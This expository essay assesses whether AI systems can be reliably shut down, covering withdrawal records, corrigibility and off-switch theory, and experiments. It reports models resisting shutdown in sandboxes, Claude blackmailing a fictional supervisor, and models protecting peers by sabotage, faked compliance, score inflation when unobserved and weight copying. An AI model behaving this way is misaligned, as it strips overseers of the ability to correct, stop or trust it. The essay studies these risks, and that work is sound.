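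A perfect run of withdrawals is weak evidence that developers could stop any AI system, even if developers with that ability would also be somewhat better at stopping passive models, which is plausible. If they succeeded 99% of the time and developers without that ability succeeded 97% of the time, the probabilities of a perfect run would be 0.82 and 0.54. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, which would raise a 50% belief that developers could stop any system to 60%.

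A single successful shutdown of a system that was trying to prevent it would be much stronger evidence. If the first hypothesis gave this outcome a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and a 50% belief in the first hypothesis would rise to 90%. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model is at most slightly stronger evidence than the withdrawal of a chatbot, because it is unclear whether the model could have resisted.

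These two hypotheses do not cover every possibility. Developers might be able to stop clumsy adversaries but not skilful ones, and the record does not distinguish that possibility from the other two either. The record is strong evidence against a more pessimistic hypothesis, that developers fail to stop even passive models half the time, because a run of 20 successes would then have a probability of about one in a million. Someone who began by giving a probability of one third each to this pessimistic hypothesis, "any" and "passive only" would end with almost nothing on the pessimistic one and about 50% on each of the others. Their belief in "any" would have risen, but its odds against "passive only" would be unchanged.

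The size of that rise depends on how likely a person thought the pessimistic hypothesis was. Someone who gave it 2% and split the rest evenly between the other two would move from 49% to 50% on "any".

### How much better execution helps

The best reply to the critics is that past withdrawals rule out some ways of failing, because they show that developers have the necessary access and authority. An attempt to stop an adversarial system would also fail if either were missing, so the record must raise the estimated chance of success by some amount.

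The amount depends on what else has to go right. One can write the chance of stopping an adversarial system as a product of four factors:

P(stop) = P(detection) × P(decision) × P(execution) × P(no surviving copy)

Somebody has to detect the danger in time. The people with authority then have to decide to stop the system, and the operators have to carry out that decision on the machines they control. Finally, no copy that could continue the harm can survive elsewhere. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

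Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of detection is 0.6, the chance of a decision to stop is 0.7, the chance of successful execution is 0.8, and the chance that no copy survives is 0.5. The product is 0.17. If someone raises the execution figure to 0.99 because of a long record of smooth withdrawals, the product rises only to 0.21. Leaving execution at 0.8 and raising the chance that no copy survives to 0.9 would increase the product to 0.30.

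An optimist can fairly object that these values are too low. If each of the other three factors is 0.95, the same improvement in execution raises the product from 0.69 to 0.85, a much larger absolute gain, though the relative gain is about 24% in both cases. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the other three factors, and anyone who infers from the record that shutdown will work is tacitly assuming that they are high.

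Raising execution to 0.99 is also generous. The record supports the routine part of execution, which is having access to the machines and knowing which commands to give. It doesn't measure how often those commands work against a system that interferes with them.

The factors are also unlikely to be independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Something similar may apply to shutdown, because a system skilful enough to escape detection is probably better than average at copying itself. Suppose half of all adversarial systems are so clumsy that every step of a shutdown succeeds, and that against the other half each step has a 0.2 chance of success. The average for each step is 0.6, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.13. The true overall rate is about 0.5,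 but for the skilful half it is 0.0016. An average drawn from easy cases would therefore greatly overstate the chance of stopping the systems people fear most.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His written answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that make anything hard to shut down, a quality he calls "un-unpluggability". It leaves aside why a system might resist. The table matches each property to the factors it would mainly lower.

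| Property | Meaning | Sourbut's examples | Factor lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It gains power faster than people can respond | Flash floods, pandemics | Detection in time, decision |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its power or the harm it will do | Treacherous coups, hidden reservoirs of disease | Detection |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | The internet, decentralised insurgencies | Execution |
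| Dependence | Stopping it would hurt people who rely on it | Large banks, energy production | Decision |
| Defence | It can strike back, or deter people from trying to stop it | Armies, large companies | Execution, decision |
| Expansionism | It replicates, spreads or grows | Computer viruses, invasive species | No surviving copy |

Only robustness and defence mainly affect execution, the factor for which withdrawals provide the most evidence. Sourbut also stresses that one property can be enough to make a system hard to stop if the system has enough of it. Multiplying the factors gives the same result, because one factor close to zero brings the overall chance of stopping the system close to zero, however high the others are.

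Some of these properties can arise in a system that does nothing to resist. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, and Sourbut recalls that they plan for someone pulling out the power supply. These precautions are meant to keep services running through accidents, but they also make a service harder to stop on purpose. He argues that developers have commercial incentives to make their systems robust, fast-growing and widely relied upon. The system itself more clearly has the incentive to develop imperceptibility, defence and expansionism, which he expects to appear later, in general-purpose AI that understands its own situation. He expects the first practical obstacle to be dependence, including users' emotional attachment to AI companions.

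His comparisons with floods, banks and insurgencies show how a property can make something hard to stop, but not how likely any AI system is to acquire that property. Most past withdrawals involved systems that had little of it. He also says his list is incomplete.

### Cases missing from the record

The calculations so far assume that a record with no failures means none occurred. Medical researchers are wary of that assumption. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, advises readers who see a claim of no adverse events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a related point about crime. If 99% of a city's people report no burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from 10% of them is much weaker evidence.

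The public record of failed AI withdrawals is more complete for some kinds of system than for others. A company could hardly hide a failed attempt to withdraw a popular chatbot, because millions of users would notice that it was still answering, so few failures of that kind are probably missing from the record. Few people see an attempt to stop an internal model or an agent on a customer's network, and the company decides what to publish, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model.

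The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. In a list of 20 withdrawals, classing one case like Tay's accidental return as a failure would raise the upper bound from 14% to 22%. Copies of Galactica remained after its demo ended, so that withdrawal succeeded if the aim was to end a service, but not if it was to stop the model.

A larger gap is that the record omits withdrawals nobody attempted. Suppose 40 models have faults serious enough to justify withdrawal. Developers try to withdraw 20 of them and succeed every time. They leave the other 20 in service, either because nobody finds the fault or because withdrawal would cost too much. The record then shows 20 successes in 20 attempts, although half of the faulty models are still running. A list of withdrawals can't be used to estimate how often developers detect a serious fault or decide to withdraw the model, because they did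 both in every case on the list. If the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update had been subtler, the company might have kept the update, and the case would not be on the list.

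## Theory: when an agent has reason to resist being stopped

A record of passive systems can't show how often an adversarial one would obstruct its own shutdown. Theorists instead ask when a system would have a reason to do so. They list the actions open to the system, specify which outcomes it favours, and work out whether interfering with shutdown would bring about more of those outcomes. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, so the term covers more than language models with tools.

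Words such as "know" and "prefer" describe how such an agent behaves. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero acts as if it knows that rooks are worth more than knights, as the philosopher Thornley observed in *The shutdown problem* (2024).

### Self-preservation as a means to an end

A machine can have a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the idea with a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will understand that it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off, so it will disable its off switch as a step in fetching the coffee.

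The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. He argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different goals would tend to share them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Self-preservation is the usual example, and acquiring money or other resources is another. Omohundro also expected almost all systems to protect their goals from modification. That would matter for a rollback, since the earlier version might pursue different goals from the model it replaces.

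Russell expects AI systems to preserve themselves given "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, stresses the words "more or less", because an AI whose objective was to be switched off would be an exception. An agent also gains nothing by resisting if it will finish its task before the shutdown, or if resisting would set back its objective more than the extra running time would advance it. On Russell's argument, then, agents commonly have a reason to resist, but other reasons may outweigh it.

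### Designing an agent that tolerates correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what it would take to remove an agent's reason to resist being stopped. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and set four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

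Soares and colleagues study a small part of the problem of agents that resist being stopped, in which programmers can press a button to shut the agent down. The obvious design gives the agent its normal goal while the button is unpressed and a reward for shutting down once someone presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent may try to prevent the button press if the reward is too low, or to cause it if the reward is too high.

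An invented example shows why. An agent expects to achieve 100 units of its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. It can spend 10 units to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table gives the agent's expected total for three reward sizes.

| Reward for shutting down | Leaving the button alone | Preventing the pressing | Causing the pressing |
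|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

If the agent gets no reward for the button being pressed, it does best by keeping people away from it. With a reward of 200, it does best by getting them to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might cause harm on purpose to alarm its programmers into doing so. A reward of 100 works because it equals what the agent can achieve if it keeps running. But if the agent discovered a way to achieve 300, a reward of 100 would again be too low.

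Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term that automatically adjusts the reward so that the agent stays indifferent to the shutdown button. According to Thornley, this shows some promise, but Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents still fail to be shutdownable. An agent that is indifferent to the button also has no particular reason to keep it working.

Designers could instead add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to mislead its programmers, but none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

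### Why an uncertain agent might defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for an agent to leave its off switch working. It models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and can take it without permission, switch itself off, or propose it and let the human either permit it or switch the robot off. The first option covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

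If the human always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring, because it takes the action when the action is good and stops when it is bad. If the robot thinks the action could be either, deferring is strictly better than acting without asking or switching itself off. This depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about the action. If it expected the human to stop good and bad actions equally often, it would gain nothing by waiting.

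Real people make mistakes, and a simple version of the game shows how much these matter. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human wrongly permits or forbids it with probability e. Acting without permission has an expected value of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If the robot defers, the action goes ahead in two cases. It is good and the human rightly permits it, with probability p(1 − e), or it is bad and the human wrongly permits it, with probability (1 − p)e. The expected value of deferring is therefore

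10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Switching itself off is worth 0 to the robot. When p, the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is right, is above 0.5, acting is worth more than switching off, and the robot defers only if e, the person's chance of making a mistake, is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action, it defers only to people who it thinks make fewer mistakes than it would.

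| p | e | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

At p = 0.6, the robot accepts the judgement of someone who errs 10% of the time, but at p = 0.99 it bypasses someone who errs only 5% of the time. The very confident robot gains only 0.1 by asking even a perfect human, so a small doubt about the human's judgement is enough to make it act without asking.

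Both p and e are the robot's own estimates, so if it is 99% sure of a plan that is in fact disastrous, it makes the same calculation and goes ahead. This robot has the least reason to leave its off switch alone when it is confidently wrong, which is when the switch is most valuable.

Sometimes people would want a machine to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. In their model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, rather than erring at a fixed rate e. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any pattern of beliefs and errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that, with an imperfect human, a robot will leave its switch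 alone only if it has some uncertainty. The simple formula gives the same result, since at p = 1 the robot acts for any e above zero.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is safer to switch off but less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledge that their robot can learn about its objective only from the human. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and decide for itself whether to stop.

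#### Reasons not to ask

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the result needs implausibly strong assumptions, the first of which is that the agent values learning. By a well-known theorem, free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off, but only if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid information because it might be misled. Perfect updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real system could at best approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced one would probably realise that it might update incorrectly.

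Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that always values learning. He imagines Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her and obeying raises the average to 40.5. But people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

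Rob could still ask Alice, but with a 2% chance of a misleading answer, he would book the hotel whether she said yes or no. So an agent that wants to hear what people think may still refuse to let them decide.

The off-switch game was attractive because designers who could not specify the right goal would still have a robot that deferred to them. If deference depends on the agent's starting beliefs about people, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. An agent arguably should overrule a person who is probably mistaken, and Neth agrees that this can look reasonable if the agent's starting beliefs are sensible.

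Soares and colleagues gave an example of the same difficulty before the off-switch game appeared. Programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction but leave it uncertain how. The agent studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Because it has no doubt that internal satisfaction is the right thing to maximise, it does not take a shutdown attempt as evidence against its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's related result that an agent with wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent this.

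A deferential agent is also only as safe as the people it defers to. Conitzer points out that they have to be good at judging when to shut it down and then do it, even though they may be tempted to keep its benefits.

### Preferences about the button

The robot in the off-switch game has one particular aim, to serve a human. Thornley asks what follows for agents with almost any aim. In his first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These options change the probability that someone presses the button and nothing else, so interfering is free. He makes six assumptions about the agent:

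- Its preference between two prospects stays the same whatever other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead when it chooses.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- Shifting probability between prospects it rates equally makes no difference to it.
- If it rates A at least as highly as B, and B at least as highly as C, it rates A at least as highly as C.
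- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a better chance of getting A rather than B.

Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will reliably try to get the button pressed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button, and the agent can reduce this to 10%. Since the agent doesn't mind the act of interfering, its options differ only in the odds of getting what it prefers, so it chooses the option with the better odds.

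The theorem does not establish that any agent has a preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents often will. The second theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or rating them exactly equal. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer within each length of run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. If it rates three facts in a short run equal to three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. The agent therefore prefers one run to the other in at least 30 pairings, and a shutdown button often determines which run it gets.

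In practice, interfering takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. Thornley's third theorem suggests that this deterrent weakens as agents become more patient. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 now, it will give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. Designers could make agents impatient, but impatient agents are less useful for long tasks.

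The third assumption, that the agent doesn't mind interfering, looks easiest to break. Developers could reward an agent in training for leaving the button alone, but Thornley doubts that they could tell how general the resulting aversion to interfering was. An agent trained not to block a button might still use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it had an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. He thinks such training can be at most part of a solution.

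### What the agent cares about

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results leave out much of what would decide whether a dangerous AI system resists shutdown. He focuses narrowly on whether it is hard to design a competent agent that would accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly drastic and permanent loss. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist in some situations, though he questions how much the existing experiments show about catastrophic ones.

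His objection to instrumental convergence is that an agent may have many goals. Staying on would help it fetch the coffee, but might conflict with respecting what people want. Predicting what it will do therefore requires assumptions about which goals it has and how much weight it gives each. An existential catastrophe would also set back most goals, so an agent that foresaw one would often have its own reasons to stop.

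This argument challenges the inference from "staying on would help with a goal" to "the agent will try to stay on". It does not refute the claim that many goals give an agent some reason to stay on, and it gets weaker as the harm gets smaller. Extinction would probably ruin the plans of an agent that writes software for a company, but deleting another company's records would not. Damage on the scale that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act treats as an emergency, which starts at ten deaths or $100 million, perhaps would not either.

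Thorstad answers Thornley's first theorem with an example about his dog. The dog wants to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that prefers to stay on may prefer to stop once asked. Thorstad sees two ways a request could have this effect.

One objection to Thornley's theorem is that an agent that respects people's wishes cares whether it has defied them. It rates interfering with the button after a request as worse than not interfering, even if everything else is the same. Such an agent violates Thornley's third assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it. Thornley has doubts about training an aversion to interference, but Thorstad replies that developers would need this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and refuse requests to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys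 him but will not eat him.

The agent could also treat the shutdown request as a warning. It would then think continuing was more likely to be disastrous, and may come to prefer shutdown. If it does, all six assumptions still hold, and Thornley's theorem implies that the agent would try to get itself shut down.

The off-switch game shows how much a warning could achieve. The robot with p = 0.99 and e = 0.05 bypassed the human when a bad action cost 10. If a bad action costs 100, acting is worth 8.9 and deferring about 9.4, so the same robot defers to the same fallible human. The prospect of a catastrophe can therefore make even a very confident robot defer. But the robot has to count the catastrophe as a loss and give it some probability. Raising the stakes for people changes nothing if the robot cares only about its task or is certain that its plan is harmless. Neth doubts that designers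 can guarantee the two conditions, and Thorstad mentions Neth's objections only in a footnote.

Thorstad's appeal to requests also has a gap, because an agent can learn from a shutdown request only after somebody makes it. He himself says the problem calls for agents that do not try to prevent such requests. An agent that hides its mistakes so that nobody thinks of stopping it has received no warning. Respect for people's wishes might restrain it, but Thorstad can rely on that only with a premise about the agent's goals, which the theorists he criticises also need.

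Thorstad has a better case against another formal argument, published by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in 2023. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that would have performed optimally in training. In an unfamiliar situation, many more of these sets give the agent reason to stay on than to shut down. Thorstad replies that trained models apply what they learned to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This undermines the assumption that the sets are equally likely, but Thornley's theorems do not rely on that assumption. Thorstad's reply also gives some reason to hope that a model averse to interfering with shutdown would avoid new methods of interfering too, though it does not show how reliably.

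Thorstad shows that the theorems do not by themselves make catastrophic resistance likely, but he does not show that it is unlikely, because that too depends on what future agents will care about. Most of his objections barely apply to an ordinary agent that pursues its task and gives little weight to anything else.

### The price of a remedy

Thorstad also objects that the remedies make agents worse at their work, which he calls a safety tax. His example comes from Thornley's attempt to avoid the conclusions of his own theorems by dropping the assumption that an agent can compare any two prospects. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so it would have no reason to prolong its own run.

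Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind in 2026 in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while choosing almost at random between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that an ordinary agent would press the button whenever that led to more coins. If a short run offered 1 coin and a long run offered 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one about 50 on average.

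In this example, however, the agent gains the extra coins by delaying its shutdown, and the training was meant to make it indifferent to that gain. Giving up the coins is a drawback when people would be happy for the agent to run longer, but it is the desired behaviour when they want it to stop.

Conitzer discusses a stranger remedy, in which shutdown is the AI's main goal and useful work is its second. Developers would put the AI in a deliberately weak enclosure, with an off switch just outside it and a much stronger enclosure around both. An AI too weak to reach the switch would do its work, while one capable enough to be dangerous would break out and switch itself off. He calls the basic argument "anything but watertight", partly because the AI might cause damage on the way to the switch or create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off. He also worries that developers would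 respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and restarting the AI.

Drawbacks like these affect what companies build. Thornley warns that if the only agents that reliably shut down are useless, developers may choose useful agents that do not reliably shut down.

### Why withdrawals leave these results untested

All of these arguments concern a system that can affect its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues say it is easy to program a simple agent to stop when somebody presses a button. Problems arise only when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or creating other agents that have no button.

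A passive system can't resist being stopped. In the off-switch game, it is like a robot that can't act without permission, which the human can stop whatever the values of p and e. In Thornley's setting, the agent can only leave the button alone, so neither its preferences nor Thornley's six assumptions affect what happens to the button. Thornley makes a similar point about MuZero, which can't prevent people from shutting it down, so whether it stops depends only on what they want.

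Even if Tay had strongly preferred to stay online, it would have had no known way to act on that preference, and Microsoft could have taken it offline in the same way. Its withdrawal therefore does not test any of the theorists' results.

The theorems describe what an agent would do if it met certain conditions, and don't give the probability that a real model meets them, so critics of the shutdown argument can't treat them as a record of failures. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. A model that doesn't meet the conditions could still resist being stopped, for instance because an attacker had instructed it to.

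The theory suggests that a test of resistance to shutdown needs a system that has an action that affects its shutdown, information that a shutdown is coming or possible, and something to lose by it. If it has no such action, the system is easy to stop even if it would have resisted. Developers can try to ensure this by keeping the controls out of its reach, but Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on a system that wants to resist but can't, because a sufficiently capable one might find a way around the barrier.

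## Experiments on whether language models resist shutdown

Several research groups have built tests that meet those three conditions by giving a language model a task, letting it find out that someone is about to shut it down, and leaving it some way to interfere. Thorstad's review of the evidence treats *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) as the most comprehensive of these studies so far. Schlatter and his colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models at Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

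### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In the Palisade test, the model works inside a sandbox, an isolated test computer that it operates by typing commands. It solves a series of easy maths problems, using a command to get each one. Partway through, it sees a notice that using this command again will shut the machine down. The model can use the command anyway and leave its task unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown and carry on. The researchers count a run as resistance if the model interferes and manages to keep working.

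According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction was to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when the message gave this instruction priority over any other.

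All of those instructions were in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the same instruction when it was in the system prompt. This matters because a company that deploys an agent would naturally put a standing rule about shutdown in the system prompt. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed not to.

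Resistance also varies widely between models, even those from the same developer. In an earlier round of Palisade's tests, Grok 3 and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction. A customer who had tested Grok 3 and then moved to Grok 4 could not have predicted from the first result that Grok 4 would resist.

Even a 2% rate of resistance can cause trouble when many agents are running. If a company had to stop 100 agents, and each had an independent 2% chance of resisting, the chance that at least one would resist would be about 87%.

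These percentages measure how often a model interferes with a shutdown when it has the opportunity, not the chance that it would defeat its developer. The shutdown would have stopped the test machine, but a hosted model such as o3 was running on its developer's servers, which it could not reach from the sandbox. OpenAI could have cut off o3 at any point.

### Unclear instructions or a survival drive

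Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that a model that resisted shutdown might just be unsure which instruction took priority. The user had told it both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times under each of five conditions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, their own company's model.

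| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Also told that this took precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

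The 7% can't be compared directly with Palisade's rates, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. A model that only looked around first, or tried to submit its answers early, failed their test but would have passed Palisade's. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied every time. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, so the formula for a record without failures gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of non-compliance, though only for those instructions in that test.

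Gemini's written reasoning was consistent with this explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of non-compliant runs without the advance warning. In the discussion below the post, the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that the announcement is another puzzle.

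Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test provides little evidence of a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. They described the danger as accidental harm caused by unclear instructions. They also said their wording might fail in a modified version of the test.

Palisade's researchers agree with much of this. They say they never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and they too think the behaviour comes largely from a tendency to finish tasks. They disagree about how much the clearer wording achieved, because their own instruction to put shutdown above everything else did not eliminate resistance in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their test and found that it worked less well than their own. Palisade's researchers add that anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes a particular behaviour.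 They concede that someone could also find a prompt that produces it in this way, and that this is a fair reason for scepticism, but they say they saw resistance in about the second set-up they tried.

A small independent check supports both groups' results. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant reran Palisade's code on o4-mini. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's much larger sample. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The project tested only one model.

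How reassuring this is depends on whether people can state the right rule in advance. A critic in the discussion of DeepMind's post argued that an instruction about shutdown suppresses only one of the many unwanted behaviors that could help a model with its task, and that developers would have to forbid all the others too, including those they had not thought of. DeepMind's side replied that a model whose aims come from its instructions is fairly easy to control, since developers can tell it that certain constraints always come before the task. Both sides expect models to take steps that help them finish their assigned tasks, but they disagree about whether general constraints written in ordinary language will keep working as tasks get longer.

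The cause of a system's resistance matters to the people trying to stop it mainly because it determines the remedy. Wording the instructions more clearly helps if the model misjudged its priorities, but not if an attacker wrote the instructions. It may also fail if the model loses track of its instructions during a long task, a weakness that OpenAI tried to correct in its long-running model.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

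A system could also avoid shutdown by influencing the people who decide whether to shut it down. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 in a study of agentic misalignment, their term for harmful behaviour by agents that act against the organisation using them. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

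The full study covered 16 models, which could send emails and read sensitive information without asking for permission. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, even when their instructions explicitly prohibited this.

DeepMind's explanation does not easily fit one version of this test. Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal, so there was no unfinished task, and told them that the replacement system had the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. Some wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others wrote that they doubted the replacement really had the same priorities. A few immediately made statements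 such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic's researchers suspected that the behaviour came from a combination of a tendency towards self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion that the situation was a set-up.

That last possibility is a serious weakness. The researchers wrote an inbox that contained both a threat to the model and a way to remove that threat, and a real inbox would rarely contain both. A high rate of blackmail in such a scenario does not show how often an agent in an ordinary company would encounter or recognise a similar opportunity. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in actual use of Claude.

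Rogelberg cites a report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people's ordinary use of AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases (about 0.4%) in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something covert or deceptive. That rate is far below those in scenarios that researchers design to provoke misbehaviour. Presumably few of the users were trying to switch anything off, so the figure doesn't measure how often systems resist shutdown.

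Blackmail by an AI system would make its developer less likely to decide to stop it. Even a developer with perfect control over its servers could fail to act if the system had frightened or misled the person responsible. The remedy is more organisational than technical. For instance, several people could share the authority to stop the system, so that pressure on one of them would not be enough to prevent a shutdown.

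### Models that protect other models

The studies so far concern a model's own shutdown. Potter and colleagues (2026), from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, studied in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* what a model does when completing its task properly would get another AI agent shut down. The task was simple, such as evaluating that agent. Early reports described seven models, and the abstract of the conference paper lists eight, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

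All the models tested acted to protect another model in at least some runs. They deliberately made errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), an evaluating model sometimes graded its peer accurately when it appeared to be under observation and inflated the scores when it did not.

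Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer. The model learned of its relationship with the other agent from documents in the test environment. This differs from Palisade's result, where the model was pursuing an assigned task. But Song's team supplied the documents, and a model might treat a description of its relationship with another agent as a hint about what the scenario calls for. The finding that all the models misbehaved at least sometimes also does not show how often they did.

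The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect friends and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The researchers also mention "something resembling AI solidarity", which is a much stronger claim than the experiment can support.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication study, found the same behaviour in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, which suggests that the behaviour does not require an especially advanced model. The developer of OLMo-3-7B has published versions from several stages of its training. The effect stayed almost equally strong from the first stage of turning the model into an assistant to the finished product, although the type of misbehaviour changed. The later stages therefore apparently neither created nor removed the tendency.

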